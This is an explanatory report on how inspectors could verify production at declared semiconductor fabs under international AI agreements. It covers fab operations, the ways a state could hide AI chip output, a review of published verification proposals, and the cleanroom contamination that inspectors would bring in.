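# On-Site Inspection Inside Semiconductor Cleanrooms

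## What happens inside a chip fab, and what would an inspector be looking for?

A fab, short for semiconductor fabrication plant, is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. In an advanced fab, each wafer is a disc 300 mm across that holds dozens or hundreds of chips. Each chip sits on its own rectangle of the wafer, called a die, and a saw separates the dies at the end. Production takes place in a cleanroom, where the air is filtered to remove almost all particles because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, the largest being TSMC of Taiwan, whose main rivals are Intel and Samsung.

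The processors that train and run large AI systems come from these same factories, so several proposals for international agreements on AI would send inspectors into them. A state that accepted a limit on AI chips could evade it by making chips it never reported. Finished chips are small and easy to hide, but the few fabs that can make them are enormous. TSMC expects its shipments of wafers for AI accelerators, the specialised processors in AI data centres, to rise elevenfold between 2022 and 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026).

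These inspections cover declared fabs, meaning fabs whose existence and production a state has reported under an agreement. Finding hidden fabs is a separate task. Inside a declared fab, the inspector has to establish whether the owners make what they report and nothing more. This is hard because of how a fab works, which is easiest to see by following one wafer through the building.

### From blank wafer to finished chips

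Engineers build a chip in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above them. They make each layer with much the same cycle of steps. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of material. Another tool coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive substance, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist from a mask, the plate that holds that layer's design. A developer dissolves part of the resist, and an etching tool removes the film where the resist no longer covers it. Cleaning tools then strip off the remaining resist and etching residue, and the wafer is ready for its next film. Other steps in between include firing ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, polishing the surface flat, and taking many measurements.

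Konstantinos Ninios, an engineer at TSMC's site in Arizona, told the BBC that the whole process takes 3,000 to 4,000 steps. Tom's Hardware puts it at about 5,000. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026), which uses production data from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, mentions only hundreds. STMicroelectronics does not make leading-edge chips, which accounts for some of the gap. The rest is probably due to differences in counting, since one visit to a tool can include several rinses, bakes and measurements, which some people count as separate steps and others don't.

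A wafer returns to the same machines many times on this route, a pattern that production engineers call re-entrant flow. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected TSMC's 3-nanometre process to expose each wafer about 30 to 35 times with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which draws the finest patterns. ("3-nanometre" is a commercial label for a generation of technology and no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip.) One EUV machine may therefore process a batch of wafers in their third week of production and, immediately afterwards, another customer's wafers in their tenth.

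A wafer's cycle time, the time from its first step to its last, has grown with each generation. SemiAnalysis gave about three months for 5-nanometre wafers and longer for 3-nanometre ones. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical figure of 120 days for 2-nanometre wafers, the newest that TSMC sells. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer that promises 50 days and benefits if the norm looks slow. It is consistent, though, with Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, which puts fabrication and packaging together at around four to six months. Three to four months is a reasonable estimate for an advanced wafer.

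A wafer spends much of that time waiting. Spread over 4,000 steps, 120 days averages 43 minutes a step, including queues and transport. Part of the delay occurs because some machines process a whole batch at once, while others, including lithography machines, process one wafer at a time and leave the rest of the batch idle. A fab can also move urgent wafers, called hot lots, to the front of the queues. TSMC charges a large premium for this. Rapidus promises a 15-day cycle time for such orders, but it has yet to start mass production, so that figure is still a goal. Even so, undeclared wafers given priority at every machine could leave the fab well before ordinary wafers started on the same day.

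Long cycle times fill a fab with unfinished wafers. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona can start around 40,000 wafers a month at full capacity. If each wafer stays for four months, about 160,000 would be partway through production at any moment.

### How wafers move, and who is there

Those wafers travel in sealed plastic carriers called front-opening unified pods (FOUPs), or simply pods, which hold up to 25 wafers each and weigh 7 to 9 kg when full. The wafers in one pod usually form a lot, a group that the fab tracks and processes together. At 25 to a pod, the 160,000 wafers in the Fab 52 example would need 6,400 pods.

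Small vehicles carry the pods along a one-way track under the ceiling, using a hoist to pick them up and set them down. When a lot is due at a tool, a vehicle stops above it and lowers the pod onto the load port, a docking place on the tool's front. The port opens the pod's door into a mini-environment, a small enclosure with cleaner air than the room outside. A robot arm inside the enclosure takes out the wafers and passes them into the tool. When the tool has finished, the arm puts the wafers back in the pod, the port shuts the door, and another vehicle collects the pod. A wafer can go through the whole process without being exposed to the air in the room.

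If the next tool is busy, the pod goes to a stocker, which is an automated store, or to a smaller buffer along the track. Software makes these decisions. *Learning-Assisted Congestion-Aware Route Scheduling for Semiconductor Fab Material Control Systems* (Yin, Tu et al., 2026) describes two layers of this software. A manufacturing execution system issues a transport request, and a material control system turns the request into a route through stockers, lifts and overhead track. The paper's data come from a display-panel fab, whose equipment differs somewhat from a chip fab's. That equipment comes from several vendors, and the control system can only partly observe some of the equipment's internal queues, so the fab's own software has to estimate how long a carrier will wait. The fab's records show what each pod contains. Pods commonly carry a radio tag, and the software links the tag to a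 lot and the lot to a product.

The overhead vehicle traffic is heavy. *Trajectory-Initialized Neural Double Q-Routing for Large-Scale Overhead Hoist Transport Systems* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested routing software on a simulated fab with 608 destinations and 100 to 200 vehicles, which received one to two transport tasks a second, equivalent to 86,000 to 173,000 a day. Real systems can be much larger. Intel runs 1,700 vehicles at its Oregon site, on more than 27 miles (43 km) of track connecting nine buildings.

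Other published figures are harder to interpret. MobileSyrup (2025), a technology site whose reporter toured Fab 52, says the fab has more than 30 miles of track and is over a mile wide. Both figures probably include the neighbouring fabs, since visitors can walk from Fab 42 into Fab 52 without leaving the cleanroom. Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026) reports that TSMC's video of its Arizona fab puts the number of pods at around 700. That looks too low for a total, because 700 pods hold at most 17,500 wafers, and with a cycle time of three months the fab would finish fewer than 6,000 wafers a month. The figure more likely counts vehicles, or the pods in motion at one time. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives an ultra-rare video look inside its fabs* describes the footage as showing hundreds of pods moving along what TSMC calls its silver highway.

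A typical Intel fab has about 1,200 tools, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. ServeTheHome noticed on a visit to Fab 52 that the tools can stand close together because the wafers arrive from above, but the halls are still very large. TSMC's director of facilities in Arizona told AZ Big Media that the company's first fab building there is about the size of 13 American football fields (roughly 70,000 square metres). Intel's two Oregon factories together cover a little more than 12 football fields.

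Intel describes a fab as having four levels, one of which is the cleanroom. Fans and filters on the top level send clean air down into the cleanroom. The sub-fab is under the cleanroom and has two floors in Intel's buildings. The upper floor holds thousands of pumps, transformers and power cabinets, along with the pipes that bring gases and liquids to each tool and remove waste and exhaust. The lower floor holds the electrical panels, large supply mains, chillers and compressors. Intel counts 1,500 pieces of utility equipment for its 1,200 tools. Workers in the sub-fab wear hard hats and safety glasses and do not need full cleanroom suits.

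Automation has replaced people in handling wafers, but visitors to Intel's Arizona site in 2025 still saw many people on the cleanroom floor. MobileSyrup's reporter saw suited workers bustling about, and ServeTheHome remarked on how many people work there despite the automation. TechFinitive's *Inside Intel's Fab 52 and the Intel 18A process* describes passing numerous engineers on a five-minute walk through Fab 42, where they were keeping the machines running.

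"Few" is still a fair word for a place this size. Evertiq reports that TSMC's Arizona site has around 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff. A fab runs day and night, so it has to divide its shift workers among several crews. Even if all 3,000 worked shifts in four crews, only 750 would be on site at once, and many of those would be in offices, control rooms or the sub-fab. A reasonable guess is that a few hundred people would be in the cleanroom, fewer than the number of tools in a fab of Intel's typical size.

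### What an inspector would look for

A company that wanted to make undeclared AI chips in a declared fab would need almost nothing the fab doesn't already have. The wafers would go through the same tools in the same kind of pod, and the technicians who maintain those tools don't need to know whose wafers are inside. Work at night would not look unusual either. TechFinitive notes that with about $25 to $30 billion invested in a leading fab, the owner runs it around the clock from the day it opens until the day it closes. An undeclared run, meaning wafers that the fab omits from its reports or reports as a different product, would therefore take place alongside declared work.

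One more lot would not attract attention on the production line either. Yeganeh and colleagues treat fab control as a series of choices in which software picks the next lot whenever a tool becomes free, from a list that can include thousands of candidates. In their simulations, based on real industrial data, six hours of operation often involved thousands of these choices.

An inspector could look for four kinds of discrepancy: extra wafers, false product labels, undeclared tools and undeclared rooms. A cheating state might combine several, but each requires a different lie and different evidence to expose it.

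**Extra wafers.** The fab starts more wafers than it reports. Even a small surplus would matter to an agreement on AI. Many AI processors use dies larger than 500 square millimetres, and a 300 mm wafer has room for about 110 dies of 500 square millimetres. A thousand extra wafers a month could therefore yield up to 110,000 large dies a month, less those with defects. In a fab the size of Fab 52, those wafers would be 2.5% of monthly starts and would add 160 pods to the 6,400 already in the building.

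An inspector might calculate how many wafers the tools could have made and compare that with the reports, instead of counting pods. Capacity is hard to estimate, though, because fabs keep getting more out of the same equipment. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July 2026 that the company was raising productivity in all its fabs to produce more wafers. High demand helps the inspector. Advanced fabs are very busy at present, and TSMC's customers have to pay for their capacity around six months before manufacturing starts, according to Culpium. Hidden wafers would therefore have to displace a paying customer's or fill capacity that the state had understated from the beginning.

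A fab could report the correct number of wafers but put a false product label on them, for example by recording a lot of AI accelerators as phone processors. Leading fabs already mix such products. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes chips for Apple, AMD and Nvidia with the same family of processes. A fab could even change process generations without moving production to another factory. Tom's Hardware reports that the 3-nanometre process reuses 85% to 90% of the tools for the 5-nanometre one, which is why TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work. TSMC also shifts capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes.

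In the fab, an AI chip differs from a phone chip of the same generation mainly in the set of masks used and the pattern they leave on the wafer. The totals an inspector might check from outside, such as wafers started, hours of tool time or electricity consumed, would be much the same for both. Production planners would have to know about the lie, and probably the people who look after the masks, but hardly anyone who services the tools. Of the four, this lie looks the hardest to catch by counting, because the totals would be accurate.

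**Undeclared tools.** A fab might have more machines than it has declared, and therefore uncounted capacity. Lithography machines matter most because they are scarce and every wafer passes through them many times. SemiAnalysis once estimated that ten EUV machines could support about 15,000 3-nanometre wafers a month. Newer machines may be faster, but on that estimate one undeclared machine would add about 1,500 wafers a month, provided the fab had enough of every other kind of tool. An EUV machine is hard to bring in unnoticed. It can measure about 10 by 5 by 4 metres and weigh 150 tonnes, and Intel told MobileSyrup that production starts 14 weeks after the machine arrives.

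Smaller tools are harder to track because there are hundreds of them in close rows and the list keeps changing. Windows Central's *Inside Intel's Fab 52* reports that Intel considers every day which tools to replace or upgrade, and describes a factory that seemed constantly under construction. A tool missing from last month's list could be a violation or just a delivery from last week. An inspector could tell which only if the agreement set a rule on how quickly a fab must report changes.

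**Undeclared rooms.** The last possibility is production space missing from the inspectors' plan, such as a partitioned bay or part of the building next door. Overhead transport makes this more practical. Where a track connects nine buildings, as in Oregon, a pod of wafers can leave a declared hall for a few processing steps and come back. The hidden room would need only enough tools to relieve the declared ones at their bottlenecks. But it would also need filtered air from above and its own pumps, pipes and power from below, so a company would have to disguise parts of three floors to conceal it.

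## What have proposals for AI agreements asked of fab inspectors?

Few proposals to send inspectors into fabs describe what the inspectors would do there. The first detailed scheme, still among the most specific, is in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The paper reviews how states have verified nuclear agreements, and the appendix adapts those methods to AI chips. Baker wanted to show that methods with a successful history could handle most of the verification, and he noted that the scheme was not a policy suggestion.

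### Baker's scheme

Baker imagines a treaty that obliges states to tell an international organisation where their advanced AI chips are, and where the machines that make them are. Each chip has a unique identifier. Besides understated output and undeclared machines, the scheme covers chips that go missing after the fab has declared them, or that lose features the treaty requires. Baker's measures for fabs match these evasions:

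| Measure | What it involves | Evasion it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The fab regularly reports its AI chips and chip-making machines | None directly; the other checks need these figures |
| In-line instruments | Devices on the machines or their power supplies record production levels | Understated output |
| Purchase monitoring | Verifiers look for purchases that the declarations do not explain | Understated output; undeclared machines |
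| Perimeter monitoring | Verifiers check what enters and leaves the site | Undeclared chips going out or machines coming in |
| Undeclared item inspections | Inspectors search the fab for chip-making machines | Undeclared machines |
| Design information verification | Inspectors compare the building with its declared layout | Secret rooms |
| Diversion inspections | Inspectors pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips | Declared chips that have gone missing |
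| Tampering inspections | Inspectors examine a random sample of chips | Missing or altered features |

Only the searches for machines and rooms clearly require a person in the cleanroom. Baker relies on instruments, purchase records and the perimeter to detect hidden wafers. This division is sensible because a lithography machine stays in place, while a pod of extra wafers moves among thousands of similar pods. But even in this detailed scheme, an inspector on the floor has no direct part in catching an undeclared production run on declared machines. Diversion inspections would not help either, because a chip that was never entered in the register has no identifier for the inspector to pick.

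Baker worked out a search procedure for data centres. Inspectors would count the chips in server rooms, read the identifiers on some of them, look inside rooms that supposedly hold none, and check anything that leaves a room before they have inspected it. For fabs, he says only that inspectors should do the same with machines instead of chips.

He also considers inspecting the chip-making machines to confirm that they build the required features into each chip. He warns that this could be much harder technically and more disruptive than examining finished chips, and could raise stronger fears about exposing secrets. His warning is about checking for required features, but an inspector looking for hidden runs would probably meet the same objections if they asked to stop a tool and see which wafers were inside.

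Baker's cost estimates also depend on how much inspections disrupt production. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants and takes a full inventory of most of them once a year. At a large plant this can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, and plants tend to shut down for it. Baker estimates that these interruptions cost about 0.002% of gross world product, and that inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost around 0.006%. The second figure assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without stopping production, for instance by monitoring what goes into and comes out of the machines. If they can't, he says, costs could be much higher. Nuclear inspectors can often count material while it is stationary, but inspectors in a fab the size of Intel's Fab 52 would have to count about 160,000 wafers as they move through production.

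Baker tentatively considers his system highly reliable, and judges that some of its layers would have at least a 90% chance of detecting an attempted violation. For hidden chips, that estimate covers several measures together, including the instruments, the searches for machines, the diversion inspections and a waiting period before owners may destroy old chips. He gives no separate figure for cleanroom visits.

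He also relies on the history of nuclear inspections, in which the strongest systems have had no known major failures. However, he found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared plant under IAEA safeguards. Inspections may well have deterred such attempts, but without any attempts, the record can't show how often inspectors would have noticed one.

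### Counting and sampling

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspections to establish how many chips a fab makes and what kind. An inspector who found EUV lithography machines would know that the fab could make advanced chips, and could estimate the fab's maximum output from the number of machines or the floor area.

An upper limit would expose a fab that had hidden a large part of its capacity, but it is much less useful for detecting a small surplus. If the estimate for a fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month were 10% too high, the error would be 4,000 wafers, four times the thousand-wafer surplus in the earlier example. A limit on quantity also would not expose a false product label.

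Wasil and colleagues also suggest that inspectors could examine a sample of chips, potentially midway through production, to check that they contain whatever governance mechanisms an agreement requires, such as a means of reporting a chip's location. They consider fab inspections most relevant to this sort of check. But inspectors could also use sampling partway through production to search for hidden wafers, and of all these proposals, such sampling comes closest to a check on the wafers themselves.

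Baker gives a formula for random samples of AI chips that works equally well for pods. Suppose that *M* of the *N* pods in a fab belong to an undeclared run, and that an inspector wants a probability *p* of drawing at least one of them. The number of pods to examine is then approximately:

log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

In the Fab 52 example, a surplus of a thousand wafers a month put 160 extra pods among 6,400 declared ones. The inspector would have to examine 94 pods to have a 90% chance of drawing at least one of the extras.

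That is a small share of the total, so sample size is not the main obstacle. The calculation assumes that the inspector can draw from every pod in the building, but the fab's own software keeps the list of pods and routes them. It also assumes that the inspector will recognise an undeclared wafer. A half-finished wafer shows only the layers built so far, so the inspector would need a declared design or trustworthy records to compare it with. Wasil and colleagues do not specify how inspectors would obtain either, or remove a wafer from a running line.

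### A treaty with the methods left blank

The most complete draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the same gap. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of AI substantially smarter than humans. Under Article VI, which covers chip production, a technical body would coordinate monitoring so that the coalition could track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. Monitoring would also cover the makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and the plants that test, package and assemble the chips.

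A note in brackets leaves the definition of an AI chip, the choice of factories covered, and the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written. But the article does require that where monitoring is not feasible or not yet in place, production of AI chips must stop until the technical body approves the arrangements.

Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which allowed inspectors to stay outside designated missile factories and weigh, or in some cases x-ray, vehicles big enough to carry a relevant missile. They concede that chips are more complicated because it is hard to tell from the outside what they do, but they also write that AI chips are easy to distinguish from others, mainly by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

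Both statements can be true, but at different points in production. The memory, the most convenient identifying feature, is made on separate production lines and added to the processor during packaging, after the wafer has left the cleanroom. An inspector looking for a mislabelled wafer on the fab floor would therefore have only the circuit pattern to go by.

Other proposals cover fabs more briefly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) identifies fabrication as a choke point where verifiers could check that hardware matches its expected design, but offers this as part of an outline of the problem, not as a solution. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how people use AI chips after production. Its six layers of verification are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips,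 sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None is a fab inspection, although a whistleblower or an interview could reveal a hidden production run.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, three of which include fab inspections: those by Wasil and colleagues, by Harack and colleagues, and by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Six of the eight include some form of tracking for chip production. Only the proposal by Miotti and colleagues has neither fab inspections nor production tracking. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors who verify what chips are being used for, so under most proposals inspectors would check chips after they have left the fab.

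The comparison records whether a proposal includes at least one measure of a given type, so a brief mention counts as much as a detailed procedure. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips technically sufficient today because so few companies can make them. The weakness they see in fab controls is that secret fabs may become feasible if smaller amounts of computing power become dangerous. They do not examine how a verifier would find a secret production run in a known fab.

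### What the "ready now" ratings assume

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate the feasibility of "physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs" as high, and estimate that it would take less than a year to design and implement. They rate tracking the raw materials and components for chips as medium, at one to three years. Inspectors would confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims, builds any required features into its chips, and does not produce chips without authorisation. Cameras, interviews and inventory audits would help them check.

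A high rating on Scher and Thiergart's scale means that they know of no major technological hurdle, "even if there are some finicky details". They assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that this would make it easy to find the thousands of people many of the measures need. They call these assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the ratings, which they made quickly.

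*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection of data centres, fabs and chip stores as "currently deployable", its top category, which requires a functioning prototype or a system already in use. Ansari adds that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The evidence for the rating comes mostly from other papers. Barnett and colleagues, whom Ansari cites for high readiness, were rating inspections of data centres. For fabs, Ansari cites the view of Wasil and colleagues that inspections need some further research but no fundamentally new technology, so Ansari's rating is not independent support for that view.

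Ansari also cites a framework for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level combines short-notice inspections with continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Brundage and colleagues say such levels are not yet technically and organisationally feasible. The highest level is arguably the more relevant standard, because a state hiding wafers in a declared fab would be actively deceiving inspectors.

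Wasil and colleagues say that the expertise for fab inspections exists but that someone still has to decide what standards to require. They also warn that inspectors without highly specialised knowledge may struggle to detect violations, and that their visits would threaten trade secrets.

The ratings are most useful for judging whether trained people could visit a fab within a year or so if its owners and government cooperated. Such visits are probably possible. None of the ratings is based on a trial in which inspectors tried to find hidden wafers in a working fab, so "high feasibility" does not imply a high chance of detection.

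### Is political will the real limit?

Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement they propose would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but that the political will for it does not yet exist. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often make up for the lack of a sophisticated verification device. Applied to a fab, this suggests that determined governments could give inspectors the production records, let them interview staff and keep them on site permanently, so that a cheating state would have to get past all three checks at once.

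This is a good reason not to delay fab inspections until new technology is invented, but a weaker reason to leave the methods for later. Scher and Thiergart's main example of access replacing technology is the data centre, where inspectors can count chips in their racks. In a cleanroom, the wafers are inside closed pods, so more access would help inspectors detect a hidden production run only if they could open the pods or consult records that the fab could not easily falsify. An agreement would have to spell out those rights.

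Political will also depends partly on the inspection methods. Baker found that negotiators of nuclear agreements came under pressure to protect commercial secrets and to limit disruption and cost. A government can hardly judge those burdens for its chipmakers until the annex specifies the methods, and it may refuse a vague demand for access that it would have accepted in a precise form.

The defenders' last argument rests on Article VI, which requires production to stop where monitoring is not feasible. This rule pressures fab owners to make inspection work, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a halt is practicable because there are so few fabs. But a fab that also makes phone processors could keep running during a halt to AI chip production, and inspectors there would still have to tell AI wafers from phone wafers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete ban on new AI chips would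 need some monitoring to ensure that the remaining fabs were making only other kinds.

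## How much contamination would inspectors bring, and would it harm production?

A chipmaker that has to admit inspectors will probably object first that they would bring in contamination. People shed particles, and one particle in the wrong place can ruin a die. *Clean Spaces*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, puts the price of a new fab at $10 to $15 billion, which owners expect to recover in under three years. To do that, they need a high yield, meaning that most of the chips they start have to work.

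A fab with something to hide could also object that inspectors would contaminate the cleanroom, and an inspector at the door would find that hard to dispute. Whether to accept the objection depends on how many particles the inspectors would add to the room and how many of those could reach a wafer.

### How clean is a cleanroom?

Engineers grade a cleanroom's air by its ISO class. The classes come from ISO's *Cleanrooms and associated controlled environments* (2015), a standard that the International Organization for Standardization confirmed as current in 2021. The number of particles allowed per cubic metre is:

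10^*N* × (0.1 / *D*)^2.08

Here *N* is the class and *D* is a particle size in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The limit covers particles of that size or larger. At class 5 and 0.5 micrometres, the formula gives 100,000 × 0.0352, or about 3,520 particles per cubic metre. Each higher class allows ten times as many, so the limit is 35,200 at class 6 and 35.2 million at class 9, roughly the level in ordinary room air.

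A room's class also depends on what is happening in it during measurement. ASHRAE distinguishes between a room that is newly built and empty, one with its equipment running but nobody inside, and one in normal operation. The equipment supplier MKS warns in *Cleanroom Ultra-clean Air Delivery* that a cleanroom's rating refers to the room without equipment or people, and that people are typically the main reason its performance gets worse. An owner who turns inspectors away to keep a room within class 5 should therefore be able to show that it meets class 5 with the usual staff inside.

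ASHRAE describes most newer semiconductor cleanrooms as class 5 or cleaner, but it also reports that the industry's 2015 technology roadmap recommended only class 6 where operators are present, and possibly class 7 in future. Class 5 is therefore a strict standard for judging the effect of a group of visitors, and a cleanroom may not need to meet it during an inspection.

### How many particles does a person shed?

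Researchers measure how many particles a person sheds by putting the person in a small chamber, blowing filtered air through it and counting the particles in the air that comes out. In *Particle and microbial airborne dispersion from people*, Whyte and Hejab (2007) tested 55 people this way, 30 women and 25 men. Most worked in a pharmaceutical company's cleanrooms.

The chamber was 2 m high and 0.68 by 0.52 m across, and air flowed down through it at 700 litres a minute. Each person stood still until the particle count had dropped almost to zero, then marched on the spot to a metronome, swinging each arm in turn up to shoulder height. After a minute the concentration levelled off, because the air was removing particles as fast as the person shed them. The counter sampled 2.8 of the 700 litres each minute, so Whyte and Hejab multiplied its reading by 250.

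People wearing their own indoor clothes shed an average of 2.13 million particles of 0.5 micrometres or larger a minute. Wearing cleanroom garments over those clothes reduced the average only to 1.02 million. The garments held back a much larger share of particles of 5 micrometres or larger, which fell from 332,000 a minute to 37,300. Among people in cleanroom garments, counts of particles of 0.5 micrometres or larger ranged from 79,700 to 11.7 million a minute, and men averaged four times as many as women.

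Two other studies found that people in cleanroom suits shed far less. Carsten Moschner of Dastex, a company that sells cleanroom garments, tested the outfit people often wear in class 5 and 6 rooms: a coverall, full hood, knee-high overboots, gloves and mask. *Human source of contamination* reports that ten people wearing it over a cotton jogging suit shed an average of 106,000 particles a minute while stepping on the spot and 29,000 while standing.

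*Airborne particle and microbiological human emission rate investigation for cleanroom clothing combinations* (Romano, Milani and Joppolo, 2020) compared seven combinations of suits and underclothes. One man wore each combination for ten runs of a 12-minute routine of standing, arm movements, knee bends and gentle walking. He shed least in a disposable suit over polyester underclothes, and most in a reusable suit with a wide face opening over cotton underclothes. Bending his knees could release nearly eight times as many particles as standing still, partly because the movement pumps air out through the suit's openings.

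The table gives average emissions per minute, with Romano and colleagues' figures converted from particles per second.

| Study | Clothing and movement | 0.5 µm or larger | 5 µm or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whyte and Hejab | Indoor clothes, marching | 2,130,000 | 332,000 |
| Whyte and Hejab | Cleanroom garments, marching | 1,020,000 | 37,300 |
| Moschner | Street clothes, stepping on the spot | 1,770,000 | 44,800 |
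| Moschner | Full cleanroom suit, stepping on the spot | 106,000 | 850 |
| Romano and colleagues | Reusable suit over cotton, knee bends | 302,000 | 4,600 |
| Romano and colleagues | Disposable suit over polyester, knee bends | 10,000 | 480 |

For the smaller particles, Whyte and Hejab's figure for ordinary clothes is close to Moschner's. The tenfold gap appears only when people wear suits, so the suits probably explain more of it than the chambers do. Whyte and Hejab's garments had pores about 25 micrometres wide, and the company had used them, on average, far more than 50 times. Wear may not explain much, since Romano and colleagues found little difference between a suit washed once and the same design washed 75 times. A looser weave seems a more likely cause, and the fairly vigorous marching may also have contributed. Dastex has a commercial interest in low numbers, but Romano and colleagues'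 results are broadly in line with Moschner's.

A fab suit has much the same pieces as the suits in all three studies and differs mainly in its purpose. Drug makers worry most about bacteria, which travel on flakes of skin around 12 micrometres across, and they often sterilise the garments. Chipmakers worry about much smaller particles and about static electricity. Moschner's outfit is probably the closest to what an inspector would wear, but none of the three studies took measurements in a working fab or counted particles smaller than 0.3 micrometres. A 0.3-micrometre particle is many times wider than the finest lines on an advanced chip, so smaller particles could also do damage.

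### Six inspectors in a bay

Whyte and Hejab's average is a cautious starting point for estimating the effect of a visit. If one person sheds 1.02 million particles a minute, and each cubic metre of air may hold no more than 3,520, diluting that person's particles takes about 290 cubic metres of clean air a minute (1,020,000 / 3,520). A party of six would need about 1,740 cubic metres a minute.

Xu (2003), in *Efficient airflow design for cleanrooms improves business bottom lines*, reports average air speeds of 0.10 to 0.41 metres a second in working class 5 cleanrooms. At those speeds, a 500-square-metre bay would receive 3,000 to 12,300 cubic metres of air a minute. Six inspectors would take up 58% of the lowest flow, or 14% of the highest.

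The slow bay could have trouble, since its airflow must also dilute the particles its regular staff shed. But if the inspectors shed only as much as Moschner's walkers, diluting the particles from all six would take 180 cubic metres of clean air a minute, or 6% of the slowest flow. At class 6, the share would be 0.6%.

Even on the cautious figure, the effect across a whole fab is tiny. ASHRAE mentions recent fabs with more than 400,000 square feet (37,000 square metres) of clean area. At the slowest air speed Xu reports, such a fab would receive about 223,000 cubic metres of air a minute, and the inspectors would use less than 1% of it. If 300 people already work on the floor, six inspectors would raise the total number of particles shed by about 2%.

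The airborne contamination would not last long either. The rooms Xu describes replaced their air 100 to 480 times an hour, or once every 8 to 36 seconds. With steady mixing, five air changes remove more than 99% of airborne particles, so even the slowest of these rooms would be back to normal about three minutes after the inspectors left. Particles that had landed on a surface would stay until someone cleaned them off or knocked them loose.

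These calculations assume that the air mixes evenly, but in most fabs it flows straight down from the ceiling and out through the floor. This helps overall by carrying particles away from head height and off the floor before they can spread. But close to a person, the concentration can be well above the average. ASHRAE warns that people stir up eddies as they move, and Xu notes that faster air sometimes raised the particle count in the area under test. Where the inspectors stand and how they move could therefore matter more than the average concentration in the bay.

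Contamination also depends on who the inspector is. The person who shed 11.7 million particles a minute would need about 3,300 cubic metres of clean air, nearly twice as much as six average people. An agreement could require candidate inspectors to take a chamber test in a standard suit, so that a fab could not wait until the day of a visit to raise concerns about how many particles an inspector sheds.

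Chipmakers already accept some contamination risk from visitors. In 2025, Intel let several journalists walk through its Arizona cleanrooms while the fabs were running. Those tours make it hard to argue that any outsider in a cleanroom suit would bring in an unacceptable number of particles. They do not prove that inspectors could go anywhere, because Intel chose the route and the day.

### Why the room's air matters less than it did

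An uncovered wafer would not stay clean for long, even in very clean air. Whyte and Hejab calculate a particle's settling speed in centimetres per second as 0.0032 times the square of its diameter in micrometres, which gives 0.0008 centimetres per second for a 0.5-micrometre particle. At that speed, a 300 mm wafer, which has an area of about 0.07 square metres, would collect one such particle roughly every eight minutes in air at the class 5 limit.

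Over a cycle time of 120 days, that adds up to about 20,000 particles on one wafer. Class 3 air, with a hundredth as many particles, would still leave about 200. The estimate is rough because it ignores air currents and static and treats every particle as the smallest size in the count, but it shows why fabs keep wafers in sealed pods and mini-environments instead of relying on the room's air.

With those enclosures in place, a particle from an inspector can reach a wafer only by getting past a pod's seal or moving against the air flowing out of a mini-environment. This is also why the roadmap could recommend a lower cleanliness standard for the areas where people work. An inspector who walks down an aisle between closed tools raises the aisle's particle count, but this mostly affects the facility's reported counts rather than its wafers.

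### How a visitor could still do damage

Technicians regularly open tools to clean or repair them, and the enclosures then no longer protect surfaces that wafers will later pass or touch. A particle that lands inside could come loose days later and fall on a wafer, and if the contamination kept shedding particles, it could affect many lots before anyone found the cause. A typical Intel fab has around 1,200 tools, so a few are likely to be open during any visit. Keeping visitors several metres away from open tools is a reasonable precaution that leaves the rest of the hall accessible.

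Gases are harder to block because they pass through ordinary particle filters. Engineers call this airborne molecular contamination. Lithography is especially sensitive to it because many resists release acid where light strikes them, and traces of ammonia can neutralise the acid and spoil the pattern. People give off some ammonia in their breath and sweat. Cosmetics and perfume release other vapours, and smokers carry residue in their lungs and on their clothes. Fabs have good reason to forbid make-up and to set a waiting time after smoking.

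But an inspector who follows those rules adds little to the contamination that staff already give off. ASHRAE identifies a growing source in the fumes that escape when workers service the equipment that cleans the fab's exhaust. Air intakes can draw these fumes back into the building. Many fabs now filter for chemicals throughout the building and add extra filters at the most sensitive tools. Wafers can also give off gases that build up inside their pods, even when there are no visitors.

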